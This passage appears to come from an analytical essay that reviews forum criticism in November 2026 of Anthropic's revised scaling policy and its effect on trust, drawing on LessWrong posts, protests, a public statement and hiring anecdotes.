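### The forums' verdicts in November

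The essay came out after two weeks of unusually heavy criticism. On 19 November, the day Anthropic first sold shares to the public, Nate Soares, who has long advocated halting the development of superintelligence, posted to LessWrong. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that the company doesn't behave sensibly even by its leaders' own account of the danger. Soares didn't know whether it could be right to build a technology that threatens everyone because others would build it less safely, but he was sure that anyone who does so has a greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

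His example was an interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject. The complaint is about candour rather than the RSP, but it is relevant to version 3.0, in which Anthropic dropped a unilateral promise and took on more of a duty to warn the public and press for regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation, 11 days later, partly met that duty.

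A LessWrong user called CA23 wrote a longer and more balanced assessment. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from the company's behaviour that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use up its lead on alignment research, and then push on to superintelligence. At that point it would gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, but begins with six points in its favour:

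- Lasting safety is very hard to achieve, and few people have set out a complete plan for it.
- The strategy might be the best one if the risk of misalignment is negligible.
- People today aren't especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to want power.
- Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's.
- Commercial success brings political influence.
- Anthropic has probably made some competitors adopt safer practices than they otherwise would have.

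The last point is the most closely connected with the RSP, since other companies modelled their own policies on it. CA23's main doubt is about Anthropic's lead, which it expects to be less than a month when Anthropic needs time for alignment research. If so, one of the RSP's two remaining promises to delay is worth very little, because it applies only while Anthropic has a clear and significant lead.

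People also resumed arguing about whether a company should pause alone, a debate Karnofsky had hoped to move past in February. The new slogan for pausing alone was SURA, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström, who supports it, points to an essay against it that Scott Alexander posted on LessWrong and to replies in its favour from Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

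Mowshowitz's own verdict on the November essay depended on Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that Anthropic can set an example that competitors have to match. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that the company is also racing to superintelligence and drawing others into that race. He thinks this is a bad trade if the "top" that Anthropic sets as an example is "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself says a company can set an example without being in the lead, though he thinks the effect is weaker from behind.

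### How much has trust fallen?

Nobody seems to have surveyed forum users about Anthropic before and after a revision of the RSP, so most claims about trust are based on what particular people said or did. By early December, CA23's post had 111 karma and Soares's had 35, but those votes measure interest in the posts, not what readers had thought of Anthropic a year earlier.

The best sign of a wider change is that some former allies now oppose the company publicly. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the share sale, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September over safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic remained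 true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed the MisAnthropic Statement, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the nonprofit that led the campaign. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) quotes the statement's opening charge that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself yet "races to build it first".

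These protests were about what Anthropic is building and how fast. The signatories and demonstrators may have trusted the company's assurances less after it withdrew the promise to pause. But the statement's opening and the protesters' demand for a ban on AI that builds more powerful AI don't depend on that. The RSP can explain only part of the anger, and nobody has shown how much.

Career decisions and advice are mixed evidence of trust in Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic, and explained why at length on the EA Forum. Samin's post, from the same month, asked people considering a job there outside safety to reconsider. By contrast, the personal note *A mistake too critical of Anthropic specifically* calls earlier criticism of the company excessive. It advises anyone who insists on making AI more capable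 to do it at Anthropic, partly because the company makes sacrifices to send signals about safety. This is an anecdote about rising trust, but it is based on a comparison with other AI companies rather than on the policy.

Amodei has seen far more people decide whether to join Anthropic than anyone on the forums has. In the November essay he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of "some responsible or positive practice". He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies often then take an interest in the same practice. His account suggests that a reputation for safety helps Anthropic hire, and it might be the best evidence that the RSP was valuable to the company. But Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in have a reason to name such a practice whether or not it influenced them. Amodei also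 doesn't say how many named the RSP, or whether fewer have done so since February.
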